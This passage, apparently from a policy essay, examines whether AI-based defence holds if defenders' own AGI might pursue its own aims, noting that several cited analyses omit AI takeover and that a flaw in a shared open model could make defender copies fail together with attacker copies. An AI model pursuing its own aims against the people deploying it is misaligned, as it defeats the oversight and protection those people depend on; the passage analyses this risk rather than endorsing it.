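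The arguments for defence are much weaker if the defenders' own AGI might behave this way. Toner says the adaptation strategy does not cover AI takeover, Kapoor and colleagues leave takeover out of their analysis, and the industry letter does not discuss it. All three are mainly about people misusing AI that does what they ask, which is only part of what worries Aguirre.

Attackers and defenders might also use copies of the same released model. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a widely used open model can spread to the many products built on it. If the flaw led the model to pursue its own aims, the defenders' copies might fail at the same time as the copies they were supposed to stop. Using models from several developers would reduce this risk, but by less if those developers had trained their models on one another's outputs.
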